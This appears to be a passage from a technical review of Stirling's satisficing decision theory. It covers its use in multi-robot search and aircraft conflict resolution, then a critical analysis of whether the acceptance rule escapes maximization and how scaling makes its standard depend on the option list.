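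If no combination is acceptable to the team and to every agent, the agents lower b in small steps until one is. If several are acceptable, they choose the one with the highest team benefit. They break ties using the preferences of the agent with the most unvisited nodes within reach, then those of lower-ranking agents.

Suppose an agent is at a visited node with four neighbours, two of them unvisited. Its five options have benefits in the ratio 1:5:5:1:1, so each unvisited node has a selectability of 5/13 and each of the other options 1/13. If the costs are equal, each option has a rejectability of 1/5. At b = 1 the agent accepts only the two unvisited nodes. It becomes willing to stay put when b falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. If every combination of the agents' preferred moves would break radio contact, they negotiate by lowering b until at least one of them accepts an option that keeps the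 group in contact.

In the simulations, agents in the middle often stopped or turned back to relay messages while those at the edges went on searching. Archibald and colleagues call this emergent behaviour because they had not programmed any agent to be a relay. The result is useful but not surprising, because the team's rules forbid any move that breaks contact and then favour the combination of moves that reaches the most new nodes.

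In a small demonstration, five agents started in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, spread out across the middle and came together at the opposite corner, with few repeat visits. For the main test, Archibald and colleagues placed 100 nodes at random in a square, linked each to its four nearest neighbours, and started the agents near the centre. The table gives averages over ten such networks. Efficiency is the baseline's total divided by the number of agents, as a percentage of what each agent needed.

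| Searchers | Radio range | Nodes visited per agent | Efficiency by nodes | Efficiency by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five satisficing agents | 2 | 40 | 56% | 50% |
| Three satisficing agents | 3 | 52 | 71% | 67% |
| One satisficing agent | none needed | 121 | 92% | 94% |
| Single-agent baseline | none needed | 111 | 100% | 100% |

Each member of the five-agent team travelled about 37 per cent as far as a lone satisficing agent, whereas a perfect division of the work would have reduced this to 20 per cent. Archibald and colleagues say the team fell short because the agents all start in the same place, they have to stay near one another, and some wait at central nodes as relays. The larger team also had a shorter radio range, so the effect of adding agents can't be separated from that of restricting their movement.

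Finding the best possible search would have taken too much computation, because the task is a harder version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of places). The baseline was therefore a program that looked for good tours by a single agent. It used up to 30 minutes of computing time for each possible starting node, or up to 50 hours for a network of 100 nodes. It had information about the whole network, could choose where to start and could ignore radio contact.

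The lone satisficing agent did well against this opponent, visiting only 9 per cent more nodes while looking just far enough ahead to find the next unvisited one. But it had nobody to negotiate with, so the comparison is evidence for the search method and not for the multi-agent theory.

The most informative baseline would have been a second team under the same radio limits that skipped the individual scores and the negotiation. It would have taken the combination of moves that reached the most new nodes without breaking contact. The satisficing team already uses almost the same criterion to choose among acceptable combinations. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether letting each agent reject moves made the search better or worse.

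The experiment also leaves out much of the theory. Archibald and colleagues use no conditional preferences, and they define the team's scores and the agents' scores separately instead of deriving both from one interdependence function. The negotiation theorem therefore does not apply, and an agent may accept a move even if the team rejects every combination of moves that includes it.

### Keeping aircraft apart

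The aircraft simulations made more use of conditional preferences. Ordinarily, air traffic controllers on the ground tell pilots where to fly. Under a proposal called free flight, or airborne self-separation, pilots would choose their own routes and their aircraft would resolve conflicts among themselves. Stirling (2005) argued that optimization is inadequate for such a system because conventional utilities cannot represent the kind of cooperation it needs.

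In *A satisficing approach to free flight*, Johnson, Hill and colleagues (2005) developed a version that ranks the aircraft. A manoeuvre's benefit depends on how good the resulting route is, and its cost depends on the risk of a collision. Each aircraft adjusts its benefit scores to the preferences of higher-ranked aircraft nearby, but not to those of lower-ranked ones. Its cost scores depend only on the dangers to itself.

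The ranking prevents circular influence. It also makes deference one-way, a case that the framing axiom behind the sociality theorem handles badly.

Even so, the full interdependence function for fourteen aircraft with five possible headings each would have 5²⁸ entries, or about 4 × 10¹⁹. Johnson and colleagues ignored indirect influences and had each aircraft treat all the others it could see as one entity that summarized their choices.

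In *A Satisficing Approach to Aircraft Conflict Resolution*, Stirling, Archibald and colleagues (2008) let aircraft avoid conflicts only by changing heading at constant speed, not by slowing down or climbing. They call the way the aircraft cooperate situational altruism, meaning that an aircraft makes room for another only if the other will use that room. Hill, Johnson and colleagues (2005) had described the same idea as a controlled form of conditional altruism that lets aircraft compromise.

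The mechanism is the same as for the two delivery robots at the narrow door. Suppose aircraft B ranks below aircraft A, and their paths cross. If A strongly favours going straight, B turns. If A favours turning away for another reason, B keeps its course. An aircraft that always gave way to higher ranks would turn in this case too, making an unnecessary detour.

The Brigham Young papers report favourable results. Johnson and colleagues found the method workable in both performance and computing time. Stirling called its efficiency and flexibility promising even in dense traffic, and in a 2008 paper he and his colleagues called its safety and performance attractive.

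Researchers in Italy then built their own simulations. *Satisficing game theory for distributed conflict resolution and traffic optimisation* (Nanni, 2007) reports three-dimensional simulations of a related algorithm on traffic samples from ENAV, the Italian air traffic service. *Services for Fault-Tolerant Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Management* (Masci, Moniz and Tedeschi) reports two-dimensional tests by Deep Blue, a company in Rome.

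| Scenario | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choke point | Up to 14 aircraft start around a circle 50 nautical miles in radius and head for the opposite side, so all would meet in the middle | No aircraft came too close |
| Perpendicular flows | One stream of traffic flies left to right and another top to bottom | No aircraft came too close, however many there were, but efficiency fell as traffic grew |
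| Random flights | Up to 14 aircraft with random starting points and destinations in a square with sides of 100 nautical miles, about twice the average European density | No aircraft came too close |

These results are good but limited. Masci and colleagues describe the random-flight tests only as "several simulation runs", which are too few to establish the very low collision risk that aviation requires. They don't report how much delay or extra distance was needed to keep the aircraft apart. They also describe six other approaches to resolving conflicts but report no results for any of them on the same traffic.

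The choke point in particular needs a comparison with fixed rules, because a fixed rule can solve it. Suppose aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart and all go around the centre in the same direction, as at a roundabout. Fourteen aircraft then need a ring about 11.2 miles in radius, and each flies only about 102.5 miles instead of 100. Satisficing aircraft would have to come close to this distance to be competitive. They might do better in irregular traffic, where Masci and colleagues say there is no general guarantee that fixed rules will perform acceptably, but both methods would need to be tested on the same traffic.

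### When aircraft disagree about who gives way

Masci and colleagues point out that the ranking works only if all aircraft have the same, up-to-date information. Real aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and messages can be late, lost or corrupted. If two aircraft each believe the other ranks lower, each may keep its course and expect the other to turn.

The proposed design would prevent this with agreement protocols from computer science, which let a group of machines settle on a common value even when some messages fail. The design has three services.

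- Group membership sorts aircraft into groups by distance and makes sure that at least a majority in each group knows who belongs to it.
- Rank consistency gives the members a common view of one another, from which they can work out the same ranking. A strong version covers every aircraft in the group, and a weak version covers at least a majority.
- View augmentation tells aircraft about the members of adjacent groups.

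The services use a protocol for agreeing on a single yes or no, which the designers extend to any piece of information. In a group of 3f + 1 aircraft, the protocols tolerate faulty transmissions from up to f aircraft in each round, so a group of thirteen could tolerate four.

The weak version seems risky for avoiding collisions. In a group of thirteen, it could leave up to six aircraft with a different ranking, and two aircraft are enough for a collision. The strong version removes this danger, but the protocol may settle on a default value that contains no ranking, so the aircraft would still need a backup plan. If one aircraft reports a false position to everybody, agreement only ensures that they all have the same false report.

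Masci and colleagues had not yet tested the two halves of the system together when they wrote their paper. Similar protocols had taken hundreds of milliseconds in earlier wireless tests, but they assumed reliable links between pairs of machines, which is optimistic for aircraft radio. In *Modelling and Evaluation of a Game-Theory Approach for Airborne Conflict Resolution*, Masci and Tedeschi (2009) later simulated the aircraft game over an unreliable wireless network and described their results as preliminary.

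### Later use and current air-traffic research

Later research applied the method to drones. Li, Du and colleagues (2019) used it for groups of drones in *A satisficing conflict resolution approach for multiple UAVs*. In *Satisficing Game Approach to Conflict Resolution for Cooperative Aircraft Sharing Airspace*, Mu and Han (2021) used it for drones that share airspace with piloted aircraft. *A collision avoidance method based on satisficing game theory* adds obstacles such as storms and restricted airspace, and reports good performance in simulations with many aircraft.

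Researchers have kept studying the method, but nothing in this record indicates that an airline, air traffic service or drone operator put it into regular use. The only experiment with real vehicles, on the test track, used the rule to classify what human drivers did, not to control a car.

Air traffic control has also changed in a way that suits the method less well. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in Europe and the United States towards "systemised" airspace, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes like lanes on a motorway. This reduces pilots' choice of route, which free flight would have increased.

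Kent and colleagues divide current work on automatic conflict resolution into three main approaches. Optimization programs search for the best set of conflict-free flight paths, but they can be too slow for busy airspace, and controllers may find the paths erratic. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error in a simulator. They handle large numbers of aircraft well, but their decisions are hard to explain or verify. Rule-based programs follow procedures written by experts and are easy to understand, but they rarely check whether solving one conflict will cause another later. Game theory is also still used, including in designs that give self-interested aircraft incentives and signals to coordinate.

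Their own program, Agent Mallard, combines expert rules with simulation. It works for controllers on the ground and plans for all the aircraft in a sector together, choosing among lanes, heights and speeds. The fixed lanes greatly reduce the number of options, because a controller using headings in steps of 5 degrees could otherwise send an aircraft in any of 72 directions, at any of about 20 heights.

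The program first gives every aircraft its most efficient route and simulates the next hour of traffic. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a standard solution from a ranked list, such as moving both to parallel lanes, and simulates all the traffic again. If this causes a new conflict, it resolves that too or goes back and tries another solution. It accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in every simulated case, including changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.

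Mallard is closer to Simon's satisficing than to Stirling's, because it examines plans one at a time and stops at the first safe one. Its safety standard is fixed, so a more efficient route can't make up for a higher risk of collision. In the satisficing aircraft, by contrast, a large enough benefit can outweigh the collision risk in the cost score. The evidence for Mallard is preliminary, consisting of walkthroughs with British controllers and tests in simplified simulated traffic.

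## Is the rule really free of maximization?

Stirling and his colleagues offer the acceptance rule as an alternative to choosing the best option. Maximizing could still enter in four places: the decision about which set of options to keep, the argument for using the rule, the score each option has to reach, and the final choice among the accepted options.

### Choosing the best set

Stirling and Moon themselves define the satisficing set as the set that maximizes expected praxeic utility, a weighted sum of avoiding failure and conserving resources. Archibald and colleagues add that Levi's corresponding function for beliefs is an ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, except that it assigns values to sets of answers instead of single answers.

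Even so, Stirling and Moon insist that being adequate is "not an approximation to bestness". The set is optimal as a set, but its members need not be optimal in any sense. For example, the delivery robot's route C passes the rule at b = 1, although route B offers more benefit at the same cost. Route C has neither the lowest cost nor the greatest benefit, and it is not the best route by any measure that rewards benefit and penalizes cost, including the net score at any b.

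Maximization over sets is also easy to find. Suppose Simon's house seller, who wants at least $15,000, considers offers of $13,000, $16,000 and $18,000. If we value each offer at its price minus $15,000, the set with the highest total value contains exactly the two offers that meet the aspiration level. Yet a seller who takes $16,000 because it came first is not maximizing in any interesting sense. If this kind of maximization disqualified Stirling's rule, it would disqualify Simon's too. It matters more whether the maximization limits the agent's final choice.

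Archibald and colleagues accept the maximization at this level and call their approach "optimal failure-avoidance". They trace the idea to the philosopher William James, who held that believing truth and shunning error are separate commandments. In their example, a person's symptoms have three possible explanations: indigestion (probability 0.8), food poisoning (0.1) and an ulcer (0.1). An ulcer would be the most important to know about, so ruling it out has little value.

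| Explanation | Probability | Value of rejecting it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigestion | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.175 |
| Food poisoning | 0.1 | 0.3125 | −0.2125 |
| Ulcer | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |

At b = 1 the person keeps indigestion and the ulcer and rejects food poisoning. This set's total is 0.2125, and no other set has a higher one. The person has a 0.1 chance of having rejected the true explanation, while someone who accepted only the most likely explanation would have a 0.2 chance of being wrong. "Failure-avoidance" therefore means trying not to discard the right option, and "optimal" means best balancing that risk against the gain from narrowing the list.

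Archibald and colleagues also write that satisficing decisions "eliminate the maximum number of failure-prone actions", which is not quite what the rule does. At b = 1 it eliminates route A, which serves the delivery best. It also keeps ties, so it eliminates as few options as an optimal set allows. Their claim that satisficing generalizes optimization is better supported. If only one option passes, all the others have negative net scores, so the one that passes has the highest.

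### Choosing the best rule

Goodrich and colleagues place the maximizing one level higher. In an appendix, they derive the acceptance rule by comparing all the rules an agent could use to accept and reject options. The agent has observed something about the world and assigns probabilities to the states it might be in. Each option earns one payoff if the rule accepts it and another if the rule rejects it, and no rule may do both. In simplified notation, the value of a rule is

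H = Σ_u [w·A(u)·p(u) + (1 − w)·L(u)·(1 − p(u))].

Here p(u) is the probability that the rule accepts option u, and A(u) and L(u) are the option's accuracy and liability, averaged over the possible states. Each term in the sum involves only one option, so we can maximize the terms separately. Each term is linear in p(u), so it reaches its maximum at p(u) = 0 or p(u) = 1. The best rule therefore accepts u if w·A(u) is at least (1 − w)·L(u), and otherwise rejects it. Dividing both sides by w gives the acceptance rule.

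Suppose a driver following another car thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it will keep its speed and a 30 per cent chance that it will slow to walking pace. Following has an accuracy of 0.6 and a liability of 0.4 if the car keeps its speed, and an accuracy of 0.1 and a liability of 0.5 if it slows. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.45 and the expected liability 0.43. If w = 1/2, accepting is worth 0.225 and rejecting 0.215, so the best rule accepts following. A rule that accepted it half the time would average 0.22.

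Goodrich and colleagues justify the rule by appealing to "superlative meta-rationality", meaning optimality in the choice of rules. The agent using the rule need not do this reasoning, because a designer or evolution can select the rule beforehand. They admit that such appeals are risky, since one can always ask what justifies the standard for choosing rules, and then what justifies that. They think one can stop asking once the higher-level choice is justifiable and yields a useful rule.

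This weakens Goodrich and colleagues' objection to methods that add computing costs to the utility function and maximize the result. They complained that those methods still rest on optimality and leave the choice of criterion unexplained. But their own derivation also rests on optimality, and somebody has to choose w and the payoffs. The remaining difference is that a designer can do the maximizing in advance, so the machine doesn't have to.

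The derivation produces a tolerant rule only because H adds up a term for every option, even when just one can be taken. On the nearly empty road, passing has an accuracy of 0.9, following has 0.6, and each has a liability of 0.4. At w = 1/2, a rule that accepts both has a value of 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, while a rule that accepts passing and rejects following has a value of 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. But the driver can't both pass and follow. If we ranked the rules by the net score of the action the driver takes, maximizing would favour the stricter rule, because accepting only passing would earn 0.5, while accepting both and tossing a coin would earn 0.35 on average.

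Goodrich and colleagues answer this by picturing one agent that sets the standard and another that acts on it, though both may be parts of the same mind. They argue that the first does not know what the second will choose and should not try to predict it, because that would leave the second with nothing to decide. This is reasonable for an engineer whose machine will meet unforeseen conditions, but less convincing for a driver who sets their own standard and can already see that passing is better.

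### Two scores or one?

At a fixed b, the rule accepts an option u exactly when its net score J(u) = pS(u) − b·pR(u) is at least zero. This is Simon's test with an aspiration level of zero. Subtracting b·pR(u) from both sides of pS(u) ≥ b·pR(u) turns a standard that varies with the option into a fixed one, although Stirling and Moon contrast the two methods by saying that Simon's standard comes from outside the option and theirs from within it. An agent that knew only the net scores would accept the same options as one that knew pS(u) and b·pR(u) separately.

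Archibald and colleagues try to show how satisficing differs from optimizing with an example about buying a car. They rate five cars from 1 to 5 on performance, reliability and affordability. An optimizer adds the three ratings and picks car C. A satisficer treats performance and reliability as benefits and price as a cost, scales each to sum to 1, and compares them. The last two columns below show the net scores at two values of b.

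| Car | Sum of ratings | pS | pR | Net score at b = 1/2 | Net score at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| B | 9 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.100 | −0.067 |
| C | 10 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| D | 9 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.067 | −0.067 |

Archibald and colleagues point out that A and B have the same total, yet of the two, only A gives the buyer their money's worth at b = 1. However, the optimizer's total is just the net score at b = 1/2 multiplied by 30, plus 6. At b = 1/2, all five cars pass, and A and B tie. Their scores differ at b = 1 because the buyer now gives price twice as much weight. An optimizer who made the same change would also rank A above B, with A and C tied for first.

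The example also illustrates their claim that the optimal choice is always among the satisficing ones if both use the same criteria. The claim holds only if both also use the same b. Route A is the robot's best route at b = 0.25, but it fails the test at b = 1.

Keeping two scores is still useful when b may change. Cars A and C have equal net scores at b = 1, but at b = 1.6 only A passes. A buyer who had recorded only those net scores could not work this out. Agents that negotiate by lowering b in small steps need both scores for the same reason.

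The dominance test also needs separate scores for benefit and cost. Car D has the same benefit as C and costs more, so D is the worse buy at every b above zero. A single net score shows only that D is worse at one particular b. A designer who wants one agent's success to affect another's costs also has to keep the two scores separate. Conditional preferences alone do not require two scores, since Stirling's later conditional game theory uses one payoff function for each player.

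These are good reasons for a designer to record benefits and costs separately. But engineers who maximize several objectives also keep them separate until they have chosen the weights, so having a second score does not by itself make the rule free of maximization.

### The best option always passes

If any option passes, the one with the highest net score does too, because passing only requires a score of zero or above. Stirling and Moon regard this as a requirement of consistency, because if there is a best option by the same criteria, it ought to be good enough.

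An agent that takes the accepted option with the highest net score therefore makes the same choice it would by maximizing J over all the options without running the test, unless every option fails. Goodrich and colleagues call this policy constrained optimization, but the constraint has no effect when the scores sum to 1 and b is at most 1, because at least one option then always passes. In the unnormalized version, or at a higher b, every option may fail. The agent then behaves like a maximizer with one extra option, doing nothing, that has a net score of zero.

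Archibald and colleagues also suggest making the final choice by taking the undominated accepted option with the highest selectability, or the one with the lowest rejectability. At b = 1 the robot would take route B under the first rule and route D under the second. Neither rule maximizes the net score. At b = 0.8, for example, route A just passes with a net score of zero, and a robot that chose by selectability would take it even though B scores 0.14. But that robot is still maximizing, because it takes as much benefit as it can get without the net score falling below zero.

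The test matters more when several agents must agree. In the earlier two-agent example, where the agents individually accept only u and v, lowering the group's b to about 0.933 leads them to choose (u, v). That pair's group net score is about zero, while (u, v′) scores 0.12, so an agent maximizing the group's net score would never choose (u, v). Each agent can in effect veto options it doesn't individually accept, which can keep the group from its best combination.

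For a single agent, then, the rule departs from maximizing only if the agent doesn't maximize when choosing among the options that pass. It can instead pick one at random, continue what it was already doing, or stop at the first option that passes. It may then end up with a worse option than it could have had, and in the first two cases it may know this. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice can be rational.

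### Can it be rational to settle for less?

In *Acting and satisficing*, the philosopher Tenenbaum begins with someone who buys a nice pair of shoes at the second shop they visit. A friend says that one of Toronto's many other shoe shops probably has a nicer pair for less. The buyer replies that these are good enough, which seems sensible. Similarly, someone selling a house can reasonably accept $150,000 even if a better offer would probably come later. But if the same buyer offers both $150,000 and $160,000 in writing, and nothing else distinguishes the two offers, taking the lower one is irrational.

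Tenenbaum uses such cases to pose a dilemma. If being good enough always justified a choice, accepting the lower of the two written offers would be justified, but it isn't. If being good enough justifies a choice only in some circumstances, such as when waiting would be stressful, a maximizer can explain why. The seller accepts less money to get the best overall mix of money and peace of mind. Tenenbaum calls this person a local satisficer but a global maximizer.

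Andrew supported Stirling's multiple objectives by pointing out that people gamble and buy insurance even though both lower their expected wealth. The same reply applies here, because expected utility theory does not require anyone to maximize money. A person who dreads losing their home can maximize utility by insuring it.

Tenenbaum calls satisficing "proper" only if the rule's validity does not depend on its usefulness for maximizing. Stirling's rule does not qualify if it is justified by either of the derivations above, since both present it as the solution to a maximization problem. Its supporters could instead defend it directly, by arguing that it makes sense to choose options whose benefits are at least as great as their costs. That is closer to how they motivate the rule, but the mathematics would then describe the rule without justifying it.

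Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* draws a more detailed distinction, between satisficing and what Tucker calls motivated submaximization. It considers only situations in which the agent knows all the options and how they rank, so ignorance can't justify choosing less than the best. In motivated submaximization, an agent wants as much of a good as they can get but gives some of it up for another reason, such as respecting someone's rights or looking after their own family. Most philosophers accept that this can be appropriate. A true satisficer wants only a certain amount of the good, and wants that amount purely for its own sake.

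Most choices under the acceptance rule are of the motivated kind. A robot that takes route D instead of B gives up some benefit but saves charge. Taking C instead of B saves nothing, so only that choice looks like true satisficing, but the dominance test removes C. After that test, any accepted option with less benefit than another also has a lower cost.

Whether the robot can reasonably choose route D depends on what b means. In the derivation, b is an exact exchange rate between benefit and cost. At b = 1, the net scores already include the charge saved by taking D, so choosing D, which scores 0, over B, which scores 0.1, loses value with no compensating gain. But Stirling and colleagues also let the agent's disposition settle the final choice, so an agent with a tight budget may prefer a cheaper option. This treats b as a minimum standard and leaves the agent's actual exchange rate to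 be applied afterwards. On that reading, D is easy to defend because it suits the agent's priorities better, but a maximizer would accept that reason too.

Critics of true satisficing argue that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it, that we may ignore this reason only if something else outweighs or opposes it, and that a true satisficer has no such opposing reason. Tucker thinks that this objection and the two other most prominent ones fail, but he also finds no good argument for true satisficing, so he calls the debate a kind of stalemate. *We Are Optimizers* rejects true satisficing but considers satisficing as a means to some further end uncontroversial. Stirling and Moon credit the philosopher Michael Slote with arguing that it can be rational to choose what is merely adequate, and regret only that he gave no way to measure adequacy. Tucker reads Slote as defending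 something much closer to motivated submaximization.

In *Satisficing and substantive values*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two standards for what counts as good enough. An absolute standard sets a fixed threshold, while a comparative one requires a reasonable share of the best improvement available. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the comparative standard requires 80 per cent of the possible improvement. Someone at 20 who can reach 40 at most must go all the way to 40 under the absolute standard, but only to 36 under the comparative one. Someone at 60 who can reach 100 need do nothing under the absolute standard, but must reach 92 under the comparative one.

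Stirling's rule is closer to absolute satisficing, because an option can pass without being close to the best. But an absolute satisficer who cannot reach the threshold must do as well as possible, whereas Stirling's rule rejects every option. Hurka finds absolute satisficing very attractive for subjective values such as happiness, but warns that a principle may suit one kind of value and not another. This warning applies to designers, because selectability can measure anything. For example, it is easy to accept that a room is warm enough, but hard to accept that a rescue team has found enough survivors.

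Tenenbaum defends a form of proper satisficing, based on long-term goals with vague limits. Mary wants to run a marathon, but at each moment she would rather sing than train, and no single moment of training makes a noticeable difference. If she always does what she prefers at that moment, she will never be fit to run. She must therefore be allowed to choose running even when she would rather do something else. She must also use this permission often enough to reach her goal, though she does not have to use it at any particular moment.

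This argument is hard to apply to the acceptance rule, which applies to one action at a time and does not depend on how often a robot has already stood still.

### Relaxing the best reply

Game theorists have also moved away from strict maximizing, usually by relaxing the requirement that everyone plays a best reply. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own action. Pradelski and Tarbush's satisficing equilibrium uses rankings instead of amounts, so each player i chooses one of their top kᵢ actions, given what the others do. If every kᵢ is 1, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium without randomizing.

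The two approaches can differ sharply. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one less than the other gets 20 extra. The best reply is to undercut the other by one, or to ask for 20 if the other asks for 11, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium.

If both players ask for 20, each gets 20 and could have had 39 by asking for 19. That is a large mistake in shekels, but 20 is still each player's second-best reply. With k = 2 for both players, the equilibria are therefore (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19). Approximate equilibria first appear when ε is 8, and they involve only low requests until ε reaches 18. At (11, 12), for example, the first player cannot do better and the second could gain only 8. In experiments people tended to request high amounts, which fits the ranking approach better.

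Pradelski and Tarbush's main existence result, in the April 2026 version of their paper, is that nearly all games have an equilibrium in which one player uses a best or second-best reply and everyone else uses a best reply. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. By comparison, only about 63 per cent of games have a pure Nash equilibrium. The player allowed a second-best reply can differ from game to game, and the result fails if we choose that player in advance.

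"Nearly all" means nearly all possible preference rankings, so the result may not hold for a particular game. In one game with three players and three actions each, somebody is playing their worst reply at every combination of actions. No combination is therefore acceptable to all three players, even if each accepts a second-best reply.

Pradelski and Tarbush's concept shares only its name with Stirling's, which combines the acceptance rule with the dominance test and makes sense even for an agent acting alone. Pradelski and Tarbush use a single ranking for each player and no cost score. They judge an action by how high it ranks among that player's replies to the others, which is an extrinsic comparison in Stirling's terms.

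However, the player does not have to know the whole ranking. Someone with ten actions who examines any nine and takes the best of them always chooses one of the two best actions overall. An observer might call this satisficing, although the player has maximized over every action they examined.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner has only two options, so k = 1 allows only mutual confession and k = 2 allows all four outcomes. If we treat the ranks in the payoff matrix as amounts, approximate equilibrium also changes from allowing only mutual confession to allowing all four outcomes when ε reaches 1. Neither concept can allow only mutual stonewalling. Stirling's model can, because the modeller has already included the prisoners' concern for each other in the scores.

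## Does the rule judge each option on its own merits?

Stirling and his colleagues say that the rule judges each option on its own merits. Goodrich and colleagues write that an agent can tell whether an option is good enough "without reference to other options". According to Stirling and Moon, testing an option does not require "quantities other than those associated with itself". Stirling and colleagues describe a separate, local decision about each option.

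Goodrich and colleagues correctly claimed that the unnormalized version of the rule judges each option on its own merits. The later papers repeat the claim for selectability and rejectability, but each of these has to sum to 1 over the option set, so an option's scores depend on the other options in the set.

### How the rest of the list sets the standard

Suppose a designer starts with a raw benefit B(u) and a raw cost C(u) for each option, and divides each by its total over the list. Then pS(u) = B(u)/ΣB and pR(u) = C(u)/ΣC, and the acceptance rule becomes

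B(u)/ΣB ≥ b·C(u)/ΣC.

If every option has some cost, we can rearrange this to get

B(u)/C(u) ≥ b·(ΣB/ΣC).

The fraction ΣB/ΣC is the whole list's benefit per unit of cost. At b = 1, an option therefore passes if its own benefit per unit of cost is at least that high. This formula follows from the published definitions, though Stirling and colleagues do not state it.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a northern route or a southern one. It then finds a loop road that passes no customers.

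| Route | Parcels delivered | Charge used | Parcels per unit of charge | pS and pR without the loop | pS and pR with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.25 |
| South | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.25 |
| Loop | 0 | 10 | 0 | | 0 and 0.5 |

With two routes, the totals are 10 parcels and 10 units of charge, so at b = 1 a route has to deliver at least one parcel per unit of charge, and South fails. Adding the loop raises the total charge to 20, which lowers the standard to half a parcel per unit, so South now passes although nothing about it has changed.

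The dominance test would remove South from both lists, because North has a greater benefit at the same cost. But even an option that nothing dominates can pass or fail depending on what else is on the list. In Archibald and colleagues' example of buying a car, the five cars have a total benefit of 30 and a total cost of 15, so at b = 1 a car needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 2. Car B has the highest benefit, 8, but fails because its cost of 5 gives it a ratio of only 1.6. Suppose a sixth car is added with the worst possible rating for performance, reliability and affordability, giving it a benefit of 2 and a cost of 5. The totals become 32 and 20, the required ratio falls to 1.6, and car B passes. If two such cars are added, all five of the original cars pass.

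Removing dominated cars before scaling the scores would stop the terrible cars from having any effect, but it would not remove a car with top ratings for performance and reliability and a cost of 20. That car is too expensive to pass, but no other car dominates it because none has as much benefit. Of the original cars, only A, B and C are undominated, and B fails when only those three are considered. When the expensive car is added, benefit and cost both total 28, and B passes.

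The effect also occurs when a designer assigns the shares directly instead of deriving them from raw numbers. Suppose a new option gets a share r of the rejectability and none of the selectability. If the other options keep their proportions to one another, each one's ratio of selectability to rejectability rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r). The loop takes half of the rejectability, so it doubles the ratios of the other two routes.

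### Contraction consistency

The delivery robot accepts South from a list of three routes but rejects it from a list of two. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option accepted from one list also be accepted from any shorter list made by removing other options. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) traces the condition to Herman Chernoff's 1954 work on decision rules, with a precursor in John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. Amartya Sen called it property α.

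Anyone who always chooses the best option meets the condition, because the best option in a set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, just as the tallest student in a school is also the tallest in their class. So does an agent with a fixed aspiration level, such as a house seller who accepts any offer of at least $15,000.

Violating the condition is sometimes reasonable, because a list of options can carry information about the options on it. Tyson mentions Sen's example "Tea or heroin?", in which someone who would happily visit an acquaintance for tea might stay at home on learning that the host is also offering heroin. The loop road gives the robot no such information about South.

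Tyson's own theory attributes violations of contraction consistency to the difficulty of choosing from long lists. In his main example, options w, x, y and z have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Faced with all four, the decision maker notices only that w is worse than the others, and so accepts x, y and z. The choice is simpler without w, so the decision maker now notices that z is better than both x and y and accepts only z. Option x was acceptable on the longer list but not on the shorter one. In *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion*, Tyson (2007) describes weakening the assumption of full perception in this way as equivalent to abandoning contraction consistency.

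Tyson defines satisficing as accepting every option whose utility reaches a threshold, which may vary with the list. Stirling's rule has this form when b is at most 1, with B(u)/C(u) as the utility and b·(ΣB/ΣC) as the threshold. But Tyson's explanation does not apply here, because the robot knows all the numbers on both lists and overlooks nothing.

The rule also breaks a condition that Tyson keeps in the strongest form of his theory. Under this condition, if a list grows and at least one previously accepted option remains acceptable, all of the previously accepted options should remain acceptable. In the car example, A, C and D pass at b = 1, with D exactly meeting the standard of 2. Adding a second car identical to A raises the standard to 34/16, or about 2.1, so A and C still pass but D fails. Under Stirling's rule, adding good options makes the agent stricter, and adding bad ones makes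 it more lenient.

This could cause trouble in practice because a machine's options often come from a program that generates candidates. A route planner that produced hundreds of poor routes along with a few good ones would lower the standard for all of them. A salesperson who knew a buyer used the rule could get the buyer to accept an overpriced car by also showing some worse ones.

### Lists that are all bad or all good

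Stirling and colleagues proved that at least one option passes whenever b is 1 or less. This holds even if every option on the list is terrible, because a b of 1 or less sets the standard no higher than the list's average.

If heavy snow made each of the robot's four original routes, A to D, use ten times as much charge, each route's share of the total charge would stay the same, and so would its rejectability. At b = 1 the robot would still accept B, C and D, even if its battery did not hold enough charge to complete any of them.

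The reverse also follows from the definitions, though it does not appear in the papers alongside the published proof. At b = 1, at least one option fails unless every option's selectability equals its rejectability. If every option passed, each selectability would be at least as large as the matching rejectability. Since both sets of scores sum to 1, each pair would have to be equal. For example, if three routes deliver 12, 11 and 10 parcels for one unit of charge each, the standard is 11 parcels per unit and the robot rejects the third route, though it would accept a far worse route if the others on the list were poor enough.

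Stirling and colleagues write that "there are no bad choices" among the options that survive both of their tests. With scaled scores, this means only that the surviving options compare well enough with the rest of the list.

### Can the rule tell an agent to search more widely?

Stirling and colleagues think their approach may help with the difficult problem of deciding whether a list of options is adequate. They argue that ranking can't settle this because it gives only relative information. Their method might do better because it rests on "the fundamental properties of the options". An agent that finds nothing good enough could reconsider what it is willing to do, switch on more sensors, use more computing power or consult other sources of information.

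An agent would benefit from recognizing when no option is good enough, but scaled scores give only relative information. At b = 1, which Stirling and Moon treat as the normal setting, the agent always finds at least one option good enough.

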